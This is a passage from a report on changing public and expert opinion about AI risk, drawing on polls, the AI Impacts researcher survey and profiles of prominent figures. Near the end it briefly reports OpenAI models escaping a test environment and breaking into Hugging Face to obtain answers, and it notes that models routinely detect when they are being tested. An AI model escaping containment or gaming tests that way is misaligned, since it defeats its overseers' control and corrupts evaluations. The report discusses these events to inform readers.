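| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Gallup found the same thing among young adults with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This is the best-supported change in American opinion on AI since 2023, because it appears in two independent survey series with several waves each. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, June 2026) reported that young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

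The age pattern used to depend heavily on what pollsters asked. In 2023, older Americans were more likely than younger ones to be concerned about AI in daily life, but much less likely to worry about extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Young people were also more worried about extinction from most other causes, including asteroids. Since then, young people have clearly become more concerned about AI in daily life, but it is less clear whether their worry about extinction has changed.

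Worry about jobs is the obvious explanation, and the Pew figures give it some support. From 2024 to 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among adults under 30, 8 among those aged 30 to 49, 5 among those 65 and over, and 3 among those aged 50 to 64. Concern about AI changed by +16, +4, 0 and −9 points in those groups, so they rank in the same order on both measures. But four age groups are a small sample, and people who turn against AI for another reason will probably become more pessimistic about jobs too. Job pessimism also isn't enough on its own to raise concern, since the 50-to-64 group became slightly more pessimistic about jobs and considerably less concerned about AI.

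Other polls also show that people increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup's figure rose from 73% to 79% in the year to 2026, and Quinnipiac's from 56% to 70%. Polls differ on whether young people are the most likely to expect this. Quinnipiac found that 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 expected fewer job opportunities, more than in any older generation, while CBS News (2026) reported in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

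People are much less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. In five YouGov surveys from July 2023 to spring 2026, the share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI stayed between 34% and 36%. When Quinnipiac asked a similar question, about AI making people's own jobs obsolete, the share who were concerned fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. In YouGov's 2026 survey, only 2% said they had lost work or pay because of AI, and 74% said this hadn't happened to them or anyone they knew. The fear seems to be based more on people's view of the economy than on personal experience.

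Young adults also have other complaints. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for environmental protection, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October 2026, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that the young were driving a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and on schools. A poll that counts all this as "concern about AI" measures real concern, but most of it is not fear of losing control of AI.

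### Using AI

People who use AI a lot are less negative about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 27% of weekly users expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

Worry about AI has not fallen as use has spread, as it should have if using AI reassured people on a large scale. Users may be less worried than non-users because people who dislike AI tend not to use it. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports Pew's finding that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, yet 40% still expect AI to be bad for society and only 16% expect it to be good. Between Quinnipiac's first two waves, the share using AI to look things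 up rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. The pattern is clearest among under-30s, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes growing use of chatbots alongside views that lean negative even among the young.

But people who used AI more often were more concerned about extinction, at least in 2023. In a YouGov poll that year, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. People who said they knew more about AI were also more concerned. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 31% of those who knew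 hardly anything.

Age explains some of this, because young people use AI more, say they know more about it, and worry more about extinction from almost any cause. But people can also reasonably find a chatbot useful and be frightened by how good it is. Someone who has never tried one has less reason to be impressed, and may resent having it pushed on them.

### Politics and trust

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The 2026 figures come from a survey taken later that year than the one that found 45% of all adults concerned.

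Both groups had access to the same models, so capability cannot fully explain a 19-point rise in one group and none in the other. Liberals must have responded to AI differently or heard different things about it. Attitudes to the people who build AI may be one reason. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. Republicans remained the most trusting party in that survey, although their trust also fell.

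The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. That summer, Annenberg found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative.

### News and warnings

Experts' warnings might change public opinion more than the technology does, since most people hear about advanced AI from the news. This might explain why none of the later waves in the table exceeded the 46% that YouGov found in its first extinction poll, which it ran shortly after more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development.

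Critics of that poll thought it had suggested the idea of extinction to people. Before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and then about the pause, quoting the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll a few days later without the question on intelligence and with the pause moved to the end. It also listed AI with eight other threats and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result was again 46%. Reading the warning first evidently made little difference to how worried people said they were, though they may have heard about the letter already.

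The second poll also included an experiment. YouGov randomly gave each of its 1,000 respondents one of three versions of a question on whether they supported a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments and 61% when it described the letter and its warning. It was 60% when the question also added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research. Support was thus 4 points higher with the warning and 1 point lower once the rebuttal was added, but with about 330 people per version, the margin of error on each difference is around 7 points. Both effects could be zero, and a moderately large effect could also have gone undetected.

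That experiment measured support for a policy rather than worry, and a sentence in a questionnaire is a weaker warning than weeks of news. More strikingly, the wording that got 61% support in the second poll had got 69% in the first, only days earlier. Support may have fallen because the story was fading, but the changes in question order or the different samples could also explain the difference.

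In the Annenberg surveys, 78% of people had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in the spring of 2026, and 76% had in the summer. Even a model that alarmed specialists did not noticeably increase how much the public heard about AI, which may be why it did not increase their worry.

### September 2026

September 2026 was a better test of whether warnings matter, because they were hard to miss. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, and by the middle of the month several industry figures had publicly warned about AI, particularly rogue agents. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Six days later, Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising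 quickly* (2026) covered a survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This figure isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 45% from the spring, because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker phrase than YouGov's "cause the end of". Quinnipiac had not asked the question before, so its poll can't show whether concern had risen.

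Quinnipiac University Poll had, however, asked before about harm from AI in day-to-day life, and the figure was 53%, compared with 55% in March. This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons with identical wording, and it shows no increase in concern. People may have thought about rogue AI and everyday AI separately, since a warning about rogue AI gives them little reason to change their view of AI at home or at work. Even while the agents were in the news, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous agents doing harm.

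Pew surveyed the public afterwards, in October, and Park's main finding was that views had become more negative during 2026. More people worried that AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also found this worry to be widespread that month. But Pew's comparison covers a longer period than September, and the rise in worry among the young was already well under way by June. The warnings probably did raise fear of catastrophe for a time. Polls in 2027 will be needed to tell whether they had a lasting effect, since the expectation that a warning shot would change minds is met only if worry stays high after news coverage fades.

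### Outside the United States

Across the countries that Ipsos surveys, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous was 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This closely matches Pew's pattern, with a jump of 13 points in the year after ChatGPT's release and almost no change since. Changes in the list of countries can't plausibly explain the jump. To raise a 30-country average by 13 points, Ipsos would have had to replace about ten countries with ones where people were 40 points more nervous.

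The first encounter with ChatGPT and its rivals seems to have unsettled people in much of the world, and later improvements added little to their unease up to 2025. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose in every year of the Ipsos series, from 52% to 59%. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. Gallup found that Americans also became more positive about AI for part of that time, so their later turn against it does not necessarily make the United States an exception. Ipsos's 2025 survey ended in early April, before most of that turn.

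Worry about AI differs a great deal between countries. North Americans and Europeans are generally more nervous and less excited than people in Asia. In China and Indonesia, the most excited countries in the survey, fewer than half of respondents were nervous. Expectations about work differ in the same direction. In the US, 67% of people thought AI would eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in India, Nigeria and Mexico thought it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

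Trust in government may be part of the reason, since people who expect AI to be regulated competently have less reason to be nervous about it. Among Americans, 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest figure was 81%, in Singapore. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

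Only the jump in worry after ChatGPT and the plateau that followed are supported by both American and international polls. The surge of worry among adults under 30, the split between liberals and conservatives, and the rebound between 2025 and 2026 are findings about the United States, and they don't show whether young people in India or Indonesia have also become more worried. Worry may have risen in Britain too. In the week of the September warnings, YouGov published British results under the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

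## Have AI researchers as a group grown more worried?

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, but they did not come to see catastrophe as more likely. They may have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the team behind the only long-running survey of the field does not appear to have published anything newer than its 2023 results, so nobody can say precisely how far opinion has moved.

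### Three waves of one survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016, and its questions have barely changed. Her team invites researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences. They know the technology well, but few specialise in safety, and those in industry are less likely to reply than those in universities.

In 2016 the team wrote to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine learning conferences. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences. For the 2023 wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the list to six publication venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues under the same title, reports 738 respondents for 2022.

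| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance that AI outperforms people at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that AI outperforms people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that AI could fully automate every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median chance | 5% | 5% | 5% |
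| Extinction or similar from AI, median and mean | not asked | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control, median and mean | not asked | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar from AI within 100 years, median and mean | not asked | not asked | 5%, 14.4% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Each date in the table is the year in which the researchers' average forecast reached 50%. Some researchers gave the number of years until they would put the odds at 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave their odds for three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves.

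The year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 to 2047 in the fourteen months between the second and third survey waves, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The question's framing strongly affected the answers, but it can't explain the shift. Researchers given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given fixed periods put it 34 years away, which was still sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

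But these forecasts are not very coherent. An AI that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet researchers expected full automation of occupations to come about 70 years after AI could do every task. Yudkowsky cited the 2016 version of this gap as evidence that confident forecasts have little basis. The early end of the forecast also hardly moved. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at everything by 2025, and in 2023 they gave the same chance for 2027.

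Researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe did not change between the second survey wave, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the third, which came after GPT-4 and two widely signed public warnings about AI. Over almost the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 percentage points.

Their support for safety research did increase, but nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT. The share who wanted society to give it more priority rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, then by one point in the following year. This fits Christiano's expectation that researchers would become more concerned as AI improved, and it suggests they didn't need a popular chatbot to persuade them. However, supporting more safety research requires fairly little of them. In 2023, 54% called the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people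 really want "very important" or among the most important in the field, while 31% said working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI problems and 30% said it was less valuable.

### Why the wording changes the figure

All respondents estimated how likely it was that the long-run effect of such an AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The later waves also asked each respondent one randomly chosen version of a question specifically about extinction. One version asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, added in 2023, was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years.

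The answers to the second version are too high to be consistent with the first. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for AI in general, and its mean was about 3 points higher. The margin of error on the difference in means is a little over 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The most likely explanation is that a specific cause is easier to picture. YouGov found the same pattern among the American public, with more people concerned about extinction from AI than about extinction from any cause.

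No researcher saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The doubling of the median also makes the gap look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in their answers can move the median from 5% straight to 10%. Across the survey's four questions about outcomes this bad, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. The share was highest, at 51%, for the loss-of-control version, which is why its median was 10%.

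The words "severe disempowerment" also make all three versions hard to interpret. Grace added them to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity's future even if some people survived. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she acknowledges that literal extinction may be only a small part of what they had in mind. So it is wrong to say that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of AI killing everyone.

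### What a flat median can hide

A median can stay the same even when a large minority of researchers become much more worried, because it is the middle answer and doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from it. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If the last two raise their answers to 30% and 60%, the mean rises from 7.6% to 19.6%, but the median is still 5%.

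That does not seem to have happened between 2022 and 2023. On the general extinction question, the mean rose by half a point, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points in both years. The standard deviation would have grown if a minority had become far more alarmed, but it only went from 22 to 23 points. On the loss-of-control question, the mean fell by about a point. Only around 150 people answered each version in 2022, so the margin of error on these changes is about 4 points. The survey could have missed a modest rise in worry, but not one like that in the example.

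On the broader question about long-run effects, which many more people answered, researchers had become less worried by 2023. The mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, a drop much larger than sampling error would explain. They also gave slightly lower chances to extremely good outcomes, so their views may have been moving towards the middle in general.

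### Sooner but no riskier

Researchers moved their forecasts for powerful AI 13 years earlier without becoming more pessimistic about it, partly because most of the questions about catastrophe have no deadline. Respondents answer the question about long-run effects on the assumption that the AI will exist at some point, and the main extinction question covers the whole of the future. Someone who expected a 5% chance of disaster from AI built in 2060 can consistently keep that 5% after moving the date to 2047. Answers to the version of the extinction question limited to 100 years would be more sensitive to changing timelines, but the team has published only one wave of them.

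The flat figures are a poor test of whether researchers who had thought dangerous AI was far off became more worried, because they could have expressed that worry by predicting earlier dates.

Researchers' views on what would happen after AI surpassed people also barely changed. In all three waves, the median researcher gave about even odds that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. The argument is that AI would do nearly all research, which would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median researcher also gave a 20% chance each time that progress would speed up that much within two years of AI surpassing people.

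In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Many were more worried about other harms. Asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

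### The dispute over the method

Critics have attacked the survey on several grounds, mostly because its 5% figure has become a standard argument for taking AI risk seriously.

The most obvious problem with the survey is that 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not reply. If researchers who fear AI were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate the field's concern. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of fear.

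Her team compared a sample of respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. This might matter if those groups had different views, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

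These are good answers to the charge that AI safety enthusiasts dominated the survey, but they don't show that the median for the whole field is 5%. The true median would be lower if fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't reply would have given a chance of 5% or more, which is only nine points below the share among those who did reply. The trend is more reliable, because a bias that stays the same from wave to wave cancels out. The 2023 wave covered more venues than the earlier ones, but respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the other respondents.

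Others object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said he had declined to take part after reading them, because many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Answering some of them meant assuming that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich's refusal also means that the results are missing at least one senior sceptic. Grace concedes that some people stay away because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested they might be about 10% of those who don't reply.

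Dietterich is right about the question on long-run effects, but the extinction questions contain no such assumption and produced answers at least as high. Grace also notes that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. A deeper version of the objection is that asking researchers for a probability of extinction reveals little about what they care about most, since someone can answer "5%" and never think about the matter again.

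A related complaint is that many of the answers are unreflective. People who aren't used to estimating tiny probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and her colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

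Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that it would be strange for so many people to have written 10% or 50% by the same mistake. If more thought made people's estimates collapse, the researchers who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest numbers. But their median was 9%, though people may think about AI risk a lot because it already worries them. Her replies make it hard to believe that nearly everyone meant a negligible risk. Still, 5% is not a precise estimate, and Grace herself regards the forecasts as rough and often inconsistent.

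Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a lot of work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 wave. Grace says funding for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. To reduce bias, the team spent much of the money, $100,000, on paying respondents, which would make little sense if it planned to rig the answers. Funders can still influence research in other ways, for instance by paying for some questions and not others. But the team registered its analysis in advance and published anonymised answers. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed them and released code that anyone can use, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

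### Newer evidence

Grace's team ran a fourth wave in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on a forum for more recent surveys (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they do not appear to have come out since. Other surveys from 2024 onwards use different respondents and questions, so they can show what some researchers think now but not how much researchers' views have changed.

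In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. It published a comparison with the public in April 2025. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, almost the same share as among the public. Pew's question about daily life is weak evidence of how experts view catastrophic risk, and the earlier survey had shown that researchers can be optimistic overall while taking a small chance of disaster seriously.

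A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and the title of Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* gives its conclusion. The sample was about 50% larger than Grace's in 2023, but that doesn't help much if it is less representative. Only 4% of the people contacted replied, and AI Impacts notes that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Still, the findings of the two surveys can both be right, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and be more concerned about something else.

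In two smaller surveys, how worried researchers appear depends heavily on the question. In one, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning about them causes concern, or because concerned people are more likely to read about them. In the other survey, which AAAI published in early 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which is a view about timelines rather than danger.

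The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) may eventually provide better evidence of change, because the Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert in 2025 expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, and the members disagreed widely about how far AI would advance. Forecasts of large effects don't measure worry, since people could expect AI to matter as much as electricity and welcome it.

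Researchers closest to frontier AI development seem more alarmed, particularly about AI that builds better AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although they disagreed about whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The interviewers chose people who worked at leading companies or had published on self-improving AI, so this share is not an estimate for the whole field.

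The same worry appears in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Many employees were evidently willing to express concern publicly, but the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues disagreed or were afraid to sign. Someone could also sign a request for the means to slow down without wanting to slow down now.

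The highest estimates come from people who work on the risk for a living. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

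These figures are almost no guide to the views of AI researchers in general, because people who think the risk is small rarely make a career of reducing it. One critic thought the group was narrow even by the standards of AI safety. There was also no earlier wave of the survey, so we can't tell whether its members had become more pessimistic. The survey does help explain why shorter timelines haven't raised estimates of risk. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in their estimates. On average, attendees wanted slightly less of their community's effort to go into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while 43 of the 59 wanted more to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

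The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 is the best sign that worry has spread among researchers. Three years earlier, Grace's team asked 675 researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. A rise from 35% to more than half is far too large to be sampling error. But the newer figure covers only frontier AI and includes people who wanted to stop it altogether, so different wording or a different mix of respondents could account for some of the increase.

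## Which prominent figures changed their minds, and which did not?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter are the best-known researchers to have become alarmed about AI, and all three said so publicly in 2023. They gave much the same reason, that AI had improved far sooner than they expected. Most of the prominent people who sounded more alarmed in 2026 had already been worried for years. Well-known sceptics have mostly not changed their views on the danger, although some now expect powerful AI sooner than they used to.

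### The conversions of 2023

Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, was never especially relaxed about it. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He mainly changed his mind about how soon it would arrive. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Within days he was predicting, without much confidence, that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

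Hinton explained his reasoning to MIT Technology Review. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the language models of the time had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that models might have a better way of learning than brains do. He also argued that copies of a model can pool what each has learned by exchanging parameters, while people have to explain things to each other slowly. The first argument is open to doubt because models are trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they may hold more knowledge while learning less from each page.

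Hinton's estimate of the danger rose later and by less. In December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, up from his earlier estimate of 10%.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misjudged how far away such machines were. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. That July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. He later wrote that he had known the arguments about AI risk for years but hadn't taken them seriously enough, partly because researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could be harmful. If so, ChatGPT prompted him to reconsider arguments he already knew.

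Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind fastest. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless, and showed it giving confident answers to nonsensical questions. A year later he said on a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI would soon eclipse human beings. But he had long been uneasy. His former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell opened her 2019 book on AI by describing how he told Google engineers that their work terrified him, because it might show that human creativity was easier to mechanise than he had believed. In 2023 his fear was still largely that people would become insignificant, rather than that AI would kill them.

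Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had mainly doubted that powerful AI was close, so improvements in AI directly weakened their doubts. Christiano predicted this in 2013. It is also some evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that prominent researchers would go on calling the worry foolish, though he never claimed that all of them would.

### Partial shifts since then

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, expressed more concern about AI risk in 2025 than he had before. In 2017 he had called people who promoted doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was now in sight and would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. Meta may also have had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself, so this is weak evidence that he changed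 his mind.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible. In 2025 he said that his forecast for AGI had shortened from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems instead of only repeating learned patterns. Expecting AGI sooner did not commit him to thinking that it would be catastrophic.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, grew more worried about AI without becoming more impressed by it. He signed the 2023 pause letter despite doubting that such models would lead to AGI, because he thought unreliable AI could do plenty of harm. In July 2025 he wrote that his estimate of the chance of doom had risen from a low level, and he blamed Elon Musk's recklessness with AI.

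In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen a great deal over the previous year because of his research on AI that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. He still thought the risk was serious. His optimism depends on a technical proposal that companies would have to adopt, whereas Bostrom described people being reassured by how well existing AI works.

### Already worried, now more urgent

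Dario Amodei was already publicly concerned about AI risk in 2023, when he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. On 12 September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the risks required "even more prudence".

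One reason was an incident that summer. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI models taking a test escaped from its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, to get the answers. Amodei thought it could have been far worse. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei had changed his mind about how soon serious harm could come and which policy he preferred, but not about competition. He told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology.

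Altman's views on policy have changed several times. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he asked the Senate to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In July 2026 he suggested that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and in September he quickly agreed with Amodei. His support for regulation fell between 2023 and 2025, which is hard to attribute to better AI because AI was improving throughout.

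Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, saying "Dario is right". He had signed the pause letter in 2023 and launched his own AI company a few months later.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned. Few people outside the AI industry had heard of him before, but he became famous within a day. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which models learn from huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

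Coxon argued that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its rivals. But he worried that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners just as models were becoming harder to monitor. Models' awareness that they were being tested, for example, had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact".

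A week later he criticised Anthropic's reasoning more directly. 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Business Insider report, describes a question-and-answer session in which he rejected the idea that a race being inevitable justified joining it. He thought Anthropic had largely started the latest race, to build AI that improves itself, because its leaders believed one was coming anyway. He also thought they were too suspicious of the Chinese and American governments to believe that negotiation could work.

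His policy proposals were milder than his warning. In a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, he asked that leading companies at least agree not to accelerate the use of powerful internal models to build their successors. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* reports that he also thought a temporary halt to improving models might be necessary in extreme circumstances.

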